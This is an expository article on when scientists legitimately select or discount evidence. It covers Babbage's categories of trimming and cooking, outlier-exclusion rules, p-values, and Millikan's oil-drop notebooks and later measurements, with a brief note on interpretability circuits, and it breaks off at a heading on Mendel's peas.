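# Selecting and discounting evidence for a favoured explanation, in science and in neural network interpretability

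## What it means to select or discount evidence, and when it is legitimate

Selection of evidence means choosing which observations, analyses or examples to report, whatever the motive. Discounting is milder, because the researcher keeps a result but gives it less weight, usually by blaming the instrument or the method. Scientists do both constantly, and mostly for good reasons. Franklin (1998) wrote in *Selectivity and the Production of Experimental Results*, a history of such decisions, that "Experimenters never use all of their data in producing a result". Selection and discounting become a problem when a researcher already favours an explanation, because they can then remove whatever counts against it.

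Selection can also happen without the researcher. The economists Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen distinguish self-selection, where the people under study decide whether to be in the data, from analysts' decisions about which cases to include. Only the analysts' decisions can favour an analyst's own explanation.

The same problem arises in interpretability research, the study of what happens inside neural networks. A researcher may claim that a circuit, a small subset of a network's components and connections, carries out one task. To support the claim, the researcher chooses which examples, measurements and scores to report.

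### Babbage's terms

Much of the vocabulary for selecting and discounting evidence comes from the English mathematician Charles Babbage. In his 1830 book *Reflections on the Decline of Science in England*, he divided fraud by scientific observers into four kinds: hoaxing, forging, trimming and cooking.

A forger records observations he never made and hopes nobody will find out, whereas a hoaxer invents a finding and expects somebody to expose it eventually. Babbage's example of forgery is the Chevalier D'Angos, the only person to report the second comet of 1784. No possible orbit fitted all his positions, but the astronomer Encke later found one that matched some of them, and he could derive almost all the rest from it by assuming a one-unit slip in a logarithm. Such a slip could come from calculation but not from observation, so D'Angos had evidently calculated the positions he claimed to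 have observed.

Trimming is a subtler practice, in which the experimenter takes a little off the readings furthest above the mean and adds it to those that are too small. The readings then look more tightly grouped than they were, which gives the experimenter a reputation for precision. Babbage thought trimming less harmful than cooking because it leaves the mean unchanged.

Babbage's "cook" makes many observations and reports only those that agree. Babbage remarked that the cook would be very unlucky not to find fifteen or twenty suitable ones in a hundred. The cook may also leave the readings unchanged but try two or three formulae with different constants, then use whichever brings the results into line. Babbage's cook wanted to look accurate, but "cooking" now covers keeping only the results that fit a favoured conclusion. The best-known accusation of it concerns Robert Millikan's measurements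 of the electron's charge. Cherry-picking is a closely related practice of presenting favourable examples as if they were typical.

Babbage also explained when the charge of cooking is unfair. An astronomer might compute star positions from the only catalogue that agrees with his other results. He may have known that the other catalogues were notoriously inaccurate or that better instruments had superseded them, or he may never have heard of them. In each case he would publish the same numbers as a cook. Only the reason for the choice differs, and readers usually cannot see it. Babbage quoted with approval the French astronomer Delambre, who wanted observers to publish everything, including irregularities, and who suspected that any observer whose angles always agreed perfectly was either unusually lucky or insincere.

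### Fraud, honest bias and justified exclusion

Babbage's frauds are all deliberate, but most disputed selection probably isn't. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for, notice and trust evidence that agrees with what one already believes. In a 1960 experiment, the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 obeyed a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing further triples. Many proposed only triples that fitted their first guess, such as 8, 10, 12. The rule was "increasing numbers", so these triples could not show them that their guess was too narrow.

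In a laboratory, the same habit appears as uneven checking. When a reading looks wrong, a researcher inspects the apparatus, finds a loose connection and discards the run, but she doesn't check the readings she expected. Even if every discarded run had a real fault, any faults behind the expected readings stay in the data, and the average drifts towards her expectation without any dishonesty on her part.

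To be justified, an exclusion needs a reason that would hold whatever the result had been. Woodward (1989) explains in *Data and Phenomena* that such reasons are common because many of the causes that help to produce any piece of data are peculiar to one experimental arrangement or detector and unrelated to the phenomenon under study. Franklin gives an example from the 1964 experiment that discovered CP violation, a breakdown of the symmetry between particles and their mirror-image antiparticles. A group next door changed the setting of a magnet, the ratio between two of the experiment's counters jumped to about 20 to 1, and the team stopped and threw out the data taken in that state. The notebook entry concerns the magnet and the counters, and the team would have had the same reason to stop whatever the data showed.

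Outsiders can judge such reasons only if researchers report the exclusions. *Outlier Removal and the Relation with Reporting Errors* (Bakker and Wicherts, 2014) looked at psychology articles that did not mention removing any data. In 41% of them, the sample size did not match the degrees of freedom of the t tests, which depend on the number of observations analysed. Missing answers may explain some of these mismatches, but the articles did not mention those either.

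### Rules fixed in advance and rules fixed afterwards

One protection against uneven checking is to settle the exclusion rule before the data arrive. William Chauvenet, an American astronomer, published one of the oldest rules of this sort in 1863. The researcher takes $n$ readings, computes their mean $\bar{x}$ and standard deviation $s$ (a measure of their spread), and asks how many readings out of $n$ a normal, bell-shaped distribution would place at least as far out as the suspect reading $x$. If the expected number is below one half, she discards it:

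$$n \cdot P\left(|Z| \ge \frac{|x-\bar{x}|}{s}\right) < \frac{1}{2}$$

Suppose the readings are 9, 10, 10, 10, 11 and 50. Their mean is 16.7 and their standard deviation is 16.3, so the 50 lies about 2.04 standard deviations from the mean. A normal distribution puts about 4% of readings at least that far away, so we would expect about 0.25 such readings among six. This is below the cutoff of 0.5, so we discard the 50, and the mean of the rest is 10. The threshold for discarding a reading rises with the number of readings, from 1.96 standard deviations for ten to 2.81 for a hundred and 3.48 for a thousand.

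The criterion doesn't depend on the hoped-for answer, so two researchers with opposite hopes would discard the same readings. It is still crude, because by construction it removes, on average, about half a reading per dataset even when nothing has gone wrong. As a result, roughly four in ten clean datasets lose at least one good observation.

A post hoc rule is one the researcher chooses after seeing the results. She can try cutoffs of 2, 2.5 and 3 standard deviations, each of which would look ordinary in a published paper, and keep whichever gives the answer she wants.

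A rule for excluding data can also have the favoured answer built into it. Suppose that the true value of some quantity is 10 and that the noise is normal with standard deviation 1. A researcher who favours 10.5 keeps only the readings within 1 of it, between 9.5 and 11.5, on the ground that anything further away must be a bad measurement. Because the lower cutoff is closer to the true value, the rule removes about 31% of all readings from the bottom and only 7% from the top, which raises the mean of the remaining 62% to about 10.36. The standard deviation of the remaining readings is about 0.53.

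So the result is both shifted and falsely precise. About 62 of the 100 readings remain, and the researcher would report 10.36 with a standard error of 0.53/√62, or about 0.07. The full set would have given a value near 10 with a standard error of 0.10. The true value is more than five of her standard errors from her answer, and more data would make this worse, because the error bar shrinks while the shift stays at 0.36. A colleague who favoured 9.5 and used the mirror-image rule would get 9.64 from the same source. A method like this supports almost any nearby value its user favours, even when the user is honest.

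Writing the rule down beforehand would not have helped her, because the window also has to be independent of the favoured value. Had she centred it on the sample's own mean, the shift would have vanished, but the spread would still have fallen to about 0.54. The average would then have been sound but its precision overstated, as with the trimmer.

### The p-value, and what hidden choices do to it

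Scientists often summarise the strength of a result with a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis were true. The null hypothesis is usually that there is no effect. Many fields call a result "statistically significant" if its p-value is below 0.05. A p-value of 0.03 does not mean that the null hypothesis has a 3% chance of being true. The American Statistical Association warned against that reading in *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016).

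The definition assumes that the researcher followed one procedure and would have followed it whatever the data looked like. Selection breaks this assumption. Anyone who runs 20 independent analyses of pure noise has a 64% chance of finding at least one p-value below 0.05, and a reader who sees only that result cannot know about the other analyses. According to the association, as quoted in Wasserstein and Lazar, selective reporting leaves p-values "essentially uninterpretable". The association asked researchers to disclose how many hypotheses they explored, all their decisions about collecting data, and every analysis and p-value. A single analysis can also mislead if the researcher would have excluded other points or coded the data differently had the results been different. In the worked example, testing the null hypothesis that the true value is 10 on the 62 remaining readings gives a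 p-value below one in 100,000, even though the hypothesis is true.

Some statisticians concluded that researchers should abandon the 0.05 threshold for p-values. A 2019 editorial in one of the American Statistical Association's journals recommended dropping the phrase "statistically significant". A task force then replied that p-values remain important tools when people apply and interpret them properly, as Megan Higgs recounts in *Thoughts on "The American Statistical Association President's Task Force Statement"* (2021).

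Psychologists have argued about when it is legitimate to exclude outliers, the readings that lie far from the rest. André (2022), in *Outlier Exclusion Procedures Must be Blind to the Researcher's Hypothesis*, showed that removing outliers separately within each experimental condition raises the rate of false positives, findings of a difference where none exists. The null hypothesis is that the conditions do not differ, but setting a separate cutoff for each already assumes that they do. André recommended a single cutoff across all the data.

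Karch (2024), in *Outliers May Not Be Automatically Removed*, found that the single cut can also bias the estimated difference between groups. In one set of simulations, two groups truly differed by 0.8 standard deviations, and Karch removed every reading more than 2 standard deviations from the overall mean. This removed mostly low values from the lower group and high values from the upper one. The estimated difference was 18% too small, and the 95% confidence interval, a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time, contained it only 56% of the time. In another condition, this coverage fell from 86% with the smallest samples to 0% with the largest, because the bias stayed constant while the interval narrowed, as in the example of the readings around 10.5. Karch still recommends removing data known to be wrong, such as reaction times too fast for any human. For other outliers,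 he recommends statistical methods that tolerate them.

*The Appropriateness of Outlier Exclusion Approaches Depends on the Expected Contamination*, a commentary on André, defends excluding outliers separately within each condition when a single cutoff across all conditions would worsen selection bias. Researchers need some idea of how the bad readings arose to choose a safe exclusion rule.

### When it is rational to blame the instrument

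Discounting evidence is easier to justify than selecting it, because the discounted result remains under consideration. Probability theory determines exactly how much discounting is too much once the starting assumptions are explicit.

Suppose that a theory has probability 0.95. An instrument works with probability 0.9, and when it works it never gives a misleading reading. When it is faulty it gives a reading contrary to the theory half the time, whatever the truth. Now one contrary reading arrives. There are four possible situations:

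| Theory | Instrument | Probability beforehand | Chance of a contrary reading | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Works | 0.855 | 0 | 0 |
| True | Faulty | 0.095 | 0.5 | 0.0475 |
| False | Works | 0.045 | 1 | 0.0450 |
| False | Faulty | 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.0025 |

The products add up to 0.095, the overall chance of a contrary reading. The two rows with a faulty instrument contribute 0.05, so the probability of a fault rises from 0.10 to 0.05/0.095, or about 0.53. The rows with a true theory contribute 0.0475, so the probability of the theory falls from 0.95 to 0.0475/0.095, or 0.50.

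The researcher is therefore right to suspect the instrument, because a fault is now more likely than not. But she would be mistaken to leave the theory's probability at 0.95. If the theory is true, only a faulty instrument could have produced this reading, so the probability of a fault would also have to be at least 0.95, and nothing in the setup supports that.

A second contrary reading, from an independent instrument of the same quality, would lower the theory's probability from 0.50 to 0.05. If the second reading came from the first instrument, and any fault in it persisted, the probability would fall only to about 0.34, because one fault could explain both readings. A researcher who discounts each reading separately, starting from 0.95 both times, would not notice that the theory had become less probable.

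### Philosophers on anomalies

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that a physicist can never test a hypothesis in isolation, because deriving a prediction also requires assumptions about the instruments, the background conditions and other parts of physics. If the prediction fails, she learns that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, but she cannot deduce which. Duhem left the choice of what to reject to the good sense of physicists.

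Karl Popper wanted scientists to say beforehand which results would make them give up a theory, and he objected to adjustments whose only function was to rescue it. He accepted new auxiliary assumptions that made the theory easier to test. Thomas Kuhn argued from the history of science that researchers rarely behave this way and that science would suffer if they did. He held that every theory has anomalies, that researchers eventually resolve most of them through patient work, and that scientists abandon a framework only when serious anomalies persist and a rival is available. Imre Lakatos tried to combine parts of both views. On his account, researchers protect the hard core of a research programme by changing the assumptions around it, and this is legitimate as long as the changes lead to new predictions, some of which come true.

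Two cases from astronomy show why none of these positions is clearly better than the others. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's theory and attributed the deviation to an unseen planet, and in 1846 they found Neptune. When Mercury strayed too, they proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, but it does not exist, and general relativity later explained the deviation. The two decisions looked much alike at the time, but other people could tell them apart by checking the prediction each made.

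Duhem's problem gets worse if a scientist's theory also affects what she observes. Franklin (2015) describes one attempt to avoid this by keeping the theory of the apparatus separate from the theory of the phenomenon. In the example above, the 0.9 for the instrument has to come from a source other than the theory under test.

### Franklin on cuts in data

Franklin's 1998 study addresses the more practical question of how to tell whether a "cut" has created the effect it was meant to reveal. Cuts are selection criteria that physicists apply to keep the signal and remove the background.

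Franklin's simplest test is to vary the cut within reasonable limits and see whether the result holds. In a 1967 experiment he had worked on, physicists looked for a decay that theory predicted in about 1.6 of every 100,000 decays of a particle called the kaon. They had to find it among 16,965 recorded events. They applied a cut based on how far each particle had travelled through matter, varied the cut, and got the same rate each time. They could also argue that no such cut could create the positrons they were counting.

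The opposite happened with a supposed new particle that showed up as peaks in heavy-ion collisions during the 1980s. One of the groups, EPOS II, tuned its cuts on half of its data until a peak appeared. The same cuts produced no peak in the other half. This result and a second large experiment that found nothing persuaded physicists that the earlier peaks were chance fluctuations magnified by tuning. Franklin calls the episode good science with a wrong result. He doesn't blame the original experimenters, because they had little theory for judging which conditions mattered.

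Another check is to plant a signal and see whether the analysis recovers it. Around 1970, Joseph Weber claimed to have detected gravity waves. His critics injected pulses of acoustic energy into their own detectors and recovered them, which made it hard to blame their analysis for their failure to see gravity waves.

Franklin admits that no single procedure settles every case. Showing that cuts could produce an effect casts doubt on it without refuting it, and some real effects are fragile. The J/psi particle, for example, appeared only when the energy of each of two colliding beams equalled half the particle's mass, and it vanished when that energy changed slightly. Franklin is still confident that valid evidence eventually decides such questions, which is why Bederson (2003), in *Selectivity and Discord*, a review of Franklin's later book, counts him among the rationalists. The sociologist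 Lynch, in *Allan Franklin's Transcendental Physics*, questioned whether Franklin's case studies are evidence against the rival view that scientists' social and cognitive interests explain what they come to accept.

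## Millikan's oil drops, and the measurements that followed

The American physicist Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron, written $e$, between 1909 and 1912 by timing oil drops at the University of Chicago. The work helped win him the 1923 Nobel Prize. His main paper said he had not selected the drops, but historians who examined his notebooks in the 1970s found many more drops than he had published. Critics have accused him of cooking his data.

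### How the experiment worked

Millikan sprayed a mist of clock oil into a chamber and used a telescope to watch a single drop between two metal plates 16 millimetres apart. With the plates switched off, the drop fell at a steady speed, and he timed it over about a centimetre. He then put roughly 5,000 volts across the plates. Because the drop carried an electric charge, the field pulled it back up, and he timed the rise over the same distance. He repeated this many times. Every so often the drop caught an ion, a charged molecule, from the air, and its rise time jumped to a new value while its fall time stayed the same. Millikan could make this happen sooner by sending X-rays through the chamber.

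A drop this small moves through air at a speed proportional to the force on it. It falls at speed $v_1$ under its weight $mg$. It rises at speed $v_2$ under the electric force minus its weight, and the electric force is the field strength $F$ times the drop's total charge $e_n$. So

$$\frac{v_1}{v_2}=\frac{mg}{Fe_n-mg}\quad\text{and therefore}\quad e_n=\frac{mg}{F}\cdot\frac{v_1+v_2}{v_1}$$

For any one drop, only $v_2$ changes much. The charge is then proportional to $v_1+v_2$, and so to $1/t_g+1/t_F$, where $t_g$ is the time of fall and $t_F$ the time of rise.

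Millikan (1913), in *On the Elementary Electrical Charge and the Avogadro Constant*, printed the full timings for more than a dozen drops. Drop 6 took 11.88 seconds to fall. These are the first five charges it carried:

| Time of rise (seconds) | Units of charge, $n$ | $(1/t_g+1/t_F)/n$ |
|---|---|---|
| 80.7 | 18 | 0.005366 |
| 22.4 | 24 | 0.005371 |
| 140.6 | 17 | 0.005375 |
| 79.6 | 18 | 0.005374 |
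| 34.8 | 21 | 0.005376 |

The last column hardly changes, so the drop always carried a whole number of the same unit. The slight upward creep comes from evaporation. To find the whole numbers, Millikan started from the changes in charge, which were often only one or two units. As Pearson (2005) points out, the common factor would be hard to find from the totals. Few people would notice that 60.85, 41.28 and 69.52 are all multiples of 2.173.

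Dividing a drop's charge by the number of units it carries is a safe way to find the unit charge only when that number is fairly small. If a drop carries 18 units, dividing by 17 or 19 instead changes the result by more than 5%, and the mistake is obvious. If it carries 120, an error of one unit changes the result by less than 1%, so almost any reading lies close to a whole number of units. Millikan thought he could identify the number with certainty up to 100 or 150.

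To turn these ratios into an actual charge, he needed the mass of the drop, which was far too small to weigh. He calculated it from the falling speed with Stokes's law, which describes how a fluid resists a moving sphere:

$$v_1=\frac{2ga^2(\sigma-\rho)}{9\eta}$$

Here $a$ is the drop's radius, $\sigma$ and $\rho$ are the densities of oil and air, and $\eta$ is the viscosity of air, its resistance to flow. But Stokes's law treats air as continuous. A very small drop partly slips between the air molecules and falls faster than the law predicts, so the calculation makes the drop too heavy and its charge too large. Millikan therefore added a correction that grows as the radius or the air pressure $p$ falls:

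$$e_1^{2/3}=e^{2/3}\left(1+\frac{b}{pa}\right)$$

The apparent unit of charge for a given drop is $e_1$, and $b$ is a constant that Millikan found from the data. When he plotted $e_1^{2/3}$ against $1/pa$, the drops fell on a straight line, and he calculated $e$ from the line's height at $1/pa = 0$. The correction could be large. In units of $10^{-10}$ electrostatic units, $e_1$ was 4.991 for drop 6 and 7.777 for drop 56, which he timed at about a seventeenth of normal pressure. His final value for $e$ was 4.774 ± 0.009 in the same units, or about 1.592 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs.

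Wilcox (2016), in *Robert A. Millikan meets the credibility revolution*, describes this as an ordinary regression made awkward because the quantity Millikan wanted lies outside the range of his data. Drops large enough to need no correction fell too fast to time accurately. Lowering the pressure gave him a longer line to extrapolate from, which Wilcox considers the great improvement on Millikan's 1911 experiment.

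### Ehrenhaft's smaller charges

The Viennese physicist Felix Ehrenhaft did similar experiments, mostly with tiny metal particles, and claimed to find charges well below Millikan's unit, which he took as evidence for "subelectrons". According to *August, 1913*, a history column from the American Physical Society, this challenge prompted Millikan to improve his apparatus and collect more data.

In a 1910 paper on water drops, Millikan graded his observations with stars for quality and said openly that he had left out one uncertain drop whose charge came out about 30% too low. This gave Ehrenhaft an opening to criticise him, because Ehrenhaft was looking for just that kind of result. Ehrenhaft kept the awkward particles in his own data, which could look like the more honest practice.

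Researchers had good reasons to distrust measurements of very small particles, though. Collisions with air molecules jostle these particles (Brownian motion). They also need the largest correction to Stokes's law, and a researcher who assumes the wrong density or shape gets the wrong mass. Millikan used liquid drops because he could be surer that they were round and had the same density as the bulk oil.

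Millikan gave a similar argument against another critic, Jules Roux, who had obtained 4.17 with droplets of sulphur. Roux had taken the constant in the correction from theory, and Millikan replied that experiments on spheres of different sizes always gave a constant about half as large, which anyone could check. But he admitted that Roux's answer would still have been several per cent too low with the right constant, and he attributed the rest of the error, more speculatively, to faulty apparatus or an uncertain density for the sulphur.

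### The notebooks and the paper

Millikan's two surviving notebooks, which the Caltech archives have put online as *Oil Drop Experiment Notebooks*, run from October 1911 to April 1912. They record about 175 drops from November onwards, and the paper reports 58.

About 75 of the 175 drops came before the 63 days that the published data cover, while Millikan was still getting the apparatus to work. That leaves about 100. He did not finish the runs for around 25 of these, for instance because he lost the drop. Of the 75 or so complete runs, he published 58 and left out about 17.

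Millikan's notebook comments suggest how he chose which drops to publish. Beside one drop he wrote "Publish this Beautiful one", and beside others "Error high will not use" and "Too high by 1½%". He evidently calculated $e$ for individual drops and compared it with a value he expected, which can lead to the uneven checking described earlier.

Millikan's paper gives a different impression. He presented Table XX as a summary of "all of the 58 different drops upon which complete series of observations" were made in 60 consecutive days. Five pages later he wrote that "this is not a selected group of drops but represents all of the drops" he experimented on in that time. Earlier he described five drops of nearly equal size as the regular run of observations "rather than a selected group".

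Millikan disclosed some of his selection. He said he had preferred drops with fall times between 10 and 40 seconds, because the chronograph was unreliable for faster drops and Brownian motion disturbed slower ones. Wilcox thinks this eminently reasonable, but points out that Millikan was choosing drops by the speeds he was measuring, and that nobody knows how he arrived at those limits. He didn't apply them strictly, as the published drops include one that fell in 4.4 seconds and one that took 50.4. Wilcox finds it amusing that historians have spent decades on the hidden selection and hardly mentioned these limits.

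Millikan also based his final value on only 23 of the 58 drops, those that he observed at atmospheric pressure and that needed a small correction. Here he gave his reason and reported the average of $e^{2/3}$ both for these 23 drops and for all 58, so readers can see that the choice changed the average by 1 part in 3,400.

### Was it fraud?

The historian Gerald Holton published the first detailed study of the notebooks in 1978. He argued that Millikan and Ehrenhaft reached opposite conclusions from similar experiments because each had firm ideas about electricity before he began. Millikan was already convinced that charge came in equal units, so he treated drops that did not fit this view as faulty. Holton did not accuse Millikan of fraud. He thought researchers often need this sort of confidence to make progress with a difficult experiment.

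The journalists William Broad and Nicholas Wade judged Millikan more harshly in their 1982 book *Betrayers of the Truth*, using Holton's evidence to place him among scientists who had misrepresented their work. They objected mainly to his statement that he had published every drop, which is false whatever his reasons for leaving some out.

In 1981 Allan Franklin, whose work on cuts the previous section described, redid the calculation with the unpublished drops. According to *Flirting with Fraud*, a resource for science teachers from the SHiPS Resource Center, he found that $e$ hardly changes, whichever set of drops one uses. At most, the selection made the drops look more consistent with each other than they were, which is closer to trimming than to cooking the answer.

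The omitted drops also don't seem to have supported Ehrenhaft. William Fairbank and Franklin searched Millikan's data for fractional charges in 1982 and found no convincing evidence of any. The published timings are also evidence against him, because selecting drops by their average value of $e$ would not make the successive charges on a single drop whole multiples of one unit.

The physicist David Goodstein defended Millikan in 2001 by pointing to the context of the disputed sentence. It appears in a discussion of the correction to Stokes's law, after Millikan had limited his claim to "complete" series of observations, and Goodstein thought a fair reader would apply that limit to the sentence too. He also thought Millikan had ordinary experimental reasons for rejecting drops, such as their being too small or too large to time well.

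This defence accounts for the 25 or so unfinished runs, but it doesn't explain the 17 complete ones unless "complete" also meant that Millikan was satisfied with the run. Just before the disputed sentence, Millikan remarked that only one drop in 58 lay as much as 0.5% from the straight line. If he left out drops for being 1.5% too high, this was the claim in the paper most likely to benefit from the omission. His 1917 book, *The Electron*, repeated that he had included every drop from 60 consecutive days, without the earlier restriction to complete series.

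Millikan's selection was therefore probably honest, or at least defensible, for most of the drops, but his description of it was untrue, and readers had no way of finding out.

### What the exclusions did to the stated error

Accounts of the case disagree about how much the missing drops mattered. In his 1913 paper, Millikan didn't use the scatter of the drops to calculate the error he stated. The paper therefore doesn't support the claim, made in some accounts, that the exclusions let him state an error below half a per cent when the full data would have given something nearer 2%.

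The 0.2% uncertainty in Millikan's value of $e$, 4.774 ± 0.009, comes from possible errors in four quantities: the viscosity of air, the distance between the plates, the voltage, and the distance over which he timed the drops. He allowed each a maximum error of 0.1% and took the square root of the sum of the squares. He separately calculated a probable error of about 1 part in 3,000 from the scatter of the drops, but warned readers that it would be a mistake to think he knew $e$ that well.

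If restoring every omitted drop had tripled this probable error to 0.1%, and Millikan had combined it with the other four in the same way, the total would have risen from 0.20% to 0.22%. For the average of 75 drops to be uncertain by 2%, individual drops would have to be off by about 17%, a much larger discrepancy than "Too high by 1½%". Millikan's choice of drops made his tables look tidier but had almost no effect on the error he claimed.

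The other disagreement is about whether Millikan's value was right to within his stated error of 0.2%. His value was 1.592 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs and the modern one is 1.602 × 10⁻¹⁹, a gap of about 0.6%, which is more than three times that error. Goodstein was therefore mistaken when he wrote that the modern value lies within it.

### The viscosity of air

According to *Robert Andrews Millikan*, a short biography from the American Institute of Physics, most of the gap came from a plausible but wrong value for the viscosity of air. The charge depends on viscosity to the power 3/2, so a viscosity value about 0.4% too low would explain the whole gap. Millikan had allowed for an error of less than 0.1%.

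Millikan had also selected evidence for his viscosity value, and told his readers so. He took the measurement he judged best from each of five methods, and all five lay within 0.1% of their average. He set aside several German measurements that were about 1.3% higher, because the tubes were extremely narrow, several of the experimenters had used the same one, and none of them had been trying to measure an absolute value. Those are good reasons, and they would have applied equally if the German results had agreed with his. The German figures probably were too high. But if viscosity does account for the gap, the true viscosity lay outside the range of the five measurements he kept.

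Two of those five came from his own laboratory, where he had asked Lachlan Gilchrist and I. M. Rapp to measure viscosity in different ways. Neither knew the other's result until both had finished, and their results agreed to within 1 part in 600. This was about as careful a check as anyone could have asked for in 1913, but it did not reveal the most important error.

### Did later physicists copy Millikan?

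The physicist Richard Feynman made the later history famous in a 1974 speech, reprinted in *Surely You're Joking, Mr. Feynman!* He said that each measurement after Millikan's was a little higher than the last, until they settled at the right value. He thought this happened because physicists who got a number well above Millikan's looked for a mistake until they found one, while those who got a number close to his didn't look so hard.

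He gave no reference. SciPython's *Measurements of the electron charge over time* (2021) checked the story by collecting the published values that its author could find. These are the main measurements up to 1939, in units of 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs, and the modern value is 1.6022:

| Year | Method | Value | Stated error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1913 | Oil drop | 1.5920 | 0.0030 |
| 1928 | X-ray | 1.5924 | 0.0023 |
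| 1929 | X-ray | 1.5988 | 0.0048 |
| 1931 | X-ray | 1.6031 | 0.0010 |
| 1935 | X-ray | 1.6028 | 0.0008 |
| 1935 | X-ray | 1.6023 | 0.0002 |
| 1935 | X-ray | 1.6030 | 0.0010 |
| 1936 | Oil drop | 1.6071 | 0.0037 |
| 1936 | Oil drop | 1.5850 | 0.0027 |
| 1937 | Electron diffraction | 1.5998 | 0.0017 |
| 1939 | X-ray | 1.6019 | 0.0001 |

The value stayed where Millikan put it until 1928, then rose to slightly above the modern figure within three years. The rise came with a new method. Physicists had learned to measure X-ray wavelengths directly with finely ruled gratings, and from these they could work out the spacing of atoms in a crystal, then the number of atoms in a mole, and from that the charge on each electron. This method doesn't use the viscosity of air. People who went on using oil drops got widely scattered results, and one of the two 1936 results was lower than Millikan's.

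Feynman's explanation may still be right about some of these people. The 1928 X-ray value was within 0.03% of Millikan's, although its stated error was about 0.15% and it missed the modern value by about 0.6%. We would expect this if the experimenter had stopped looking for mistakes once he reached the accepted number, but it could also be a coincidence. A list of published values also leaves out the results that people threw away, which are the ones Feynman was talking about.

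The evidence of reluctance is better for those who recommended values for others to use. In a 1929 review of the constants, the physicist Raymond Birge gave 1.5911, slightly below Millikan's value. Millikan's *The most probable 1930 values of the electron and related constants* (1930) concluded that his 1917 value needed only small corrections for new determinations of the speed of light and the ohm. He gave 4.770 ± 0.005 in the old units. The modern figure is 4.803, so he was now off by more than six times his stated error. By 1937 Birge had moved to 1.6021.

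It wasn't unreasonable to take Millikan's number as a standard. In 1913 he could say that every other method was at least 15 times less certain than his, and a new result that disagreed with such a precise one was more likely to be wrong. But his stated error of 0.2% was too small, and an error bar that is too small can lead careful people to discount correct results. Suppose someone in the 1920s had obtained 1.602 with an error of 0.003, the same size as Millikan's. The two results would have differed by about 2.4 times their combined uncertainty, and she would have had good reason to suspect her own apparatus. If Millikan had claimed an error of 0.010, the two results would have been compatible and she would probably have published hers without hesitation.

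In *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, Henrion and Fischhoff (1986) compared historical measurements and recommended values of physical constants with later, better ones, and found that physicists consistently underestimated their errors. The blog Overcoming Bias quotes some of their figures. Of 306 estimates of particle properties, 7% lay outside a range that should have contained 98% of them. In seven smaller sets of constants, between 7% and 57% of estimates lay outside that range, with a median of 14%, when only 2% should have.

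A 1951 review combined the best available measurements of the electron's charge, at a time when nobody was copying Millikan any more. SciPython's list gives the review's value as 1.60185 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs, with an error of 0.000023 × 10⁻¹⁹. The modern value differs from that by about 14 times the error.

Henrion and Fischhoff compared their result with psychological experiments in which people are too confident in their own estimates. Their figures fit Feynman's account, because a researcher who stops checking once she gets the expected answer will miss some of her errors and understate her uncertainty. But a researcher who checks every result equally will also understate her uncertainty if she doesn't know about a problem with the viscosity of air. The study shows that physicists' error bars were too narrow, but not how often this happened because they expected the accepted value.

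### Blind analysis

Physicists can prevent some of this with blind analysis, in which they make every decision about the data before they learn the final result. They often hide the result by adding a secret number, called an offset, to it.

Suppose an experiment gives 1.602, but a computer secretly subtracts 0.017, so the analyst sees 1.585. When she corrects a problem with the voltmeter, the number on her screen goes up by 0.003, as it would have without the offset. She can still compare runs and test corrections as usual, but she can't tell whether the correction has moved her result towards the accepted value or away from it, and she has no reason to stop checking at one number rather than another. When she has finished, someone reveals the offset, and she removes it and publishes the result, whatever it is.

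The idea goes back at least to the 1930s, when the American physicist Frank Dunnington was measuring the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass. His result depended on the angle between two parts of his apparatus. He asked the machinist to set the angle at about 340 degrees but not to tell him the exact figure, and he measured it only after he had finished the analysis. Millikan could have done much the same. His value of $e$ depended on the distance between the marks in his telescope to the power 3/2, so if a colleague had told him that distance only to within 5%, he could have calculated $e$ only to within about 7.5%. He could then have judged a drop "too high by 1½%" only by comparing it with the other drops, not with an expected value of $e$.

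The Muon g−2 experiment at Fermilab is a recent example. A muon is a heavier relative of the electron, and like the electron it behaves as a tiny magnet. The researchers sent muons round a magnetic ring and measured how quickly the direction of their magnetism turned. This let them test whether the strength of the muon's magnetism matched the prediction of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles. An earlier experiment at Brookhaven National Laboratory had disagreed with the prediction by about 2 parts in a million, and many people hoped to see the disagreement again because it might mean new particles.

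The experiment needed a clock to measure a rate of rotation. Two people outside the collaboration set the clock slightly wrong, by up to 25 parts in a million, and kept the setting secret. This was roughly ten times the disagreement under investigation, so the analysts could not tell whether their result was above or below the prediction. Separate teams also added their own hidden offsets so that they could not steer towards each other's answers. In February 2021, after agreeing to publish whatever the result was, the collaboration learned the true setting and calculated a value that agreed with Brookhaven's.

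Millikan's experiment illustrates two limits of blinding. A hidden offset would not have corrected his wrong value for the viscosity of air, because he would have used the same value in a blind calculation. It would also have shifted every drop's result by the same amount, so he could still have seen which drops lay furthest from the rest and excluded them to make the results look more precise. To prevent that, he would have needed to fix a rule beforehand for excluding drops.

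Researchers sometimes find a real mistake after they have seen the result. The analysis is no longer blind if they correct it, but leaving it would mean publishing a result they know is wrong, so they usually correct it and report both results. Analysts can also work out the offset if they recognise a feature of the data whose true value they already know. Using an offset also doesn't prevent someone from inventing data.

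A blind measurement may also have to be compared with a prediction whose inputs are disputed. In 2021 the combined results from Fermilab and Brookhaven differed from the accepted prediction by 4.2 standard deviations. Part of that prediction came from other experiments, in which electrons collide with positrons, and the results of those experiments later conflicted. In 2025 an international group of theorists adopted a new prediction based on supercomputer calculations instead, and the gap largely disappeared. The secret clock had kept the Fermilab team's hopes from influencing their measurement, but it could not help the theorists decide which of the conflicting inputs to trust.

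## Mendel's peas and Fisher's test for data that fit too well

Historians could compare Millikan's published results with his notebooks. Nobody has such notebooks for the pea experiments of Gregor Mendel, the monk whose work founded genetics, so the suspicion that someone selected or altered his data rests on the published numbers. In *Has Mendel's Work Been Rediscovered?* (1936), Ronald Fisher, one of the founders of modern statistics, argued that these numbers agree with Mendel's theory more closely than chance should allow. Biologists, historians and statisticians have debated the paper since the 1960s.

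### The crosses and their ratios

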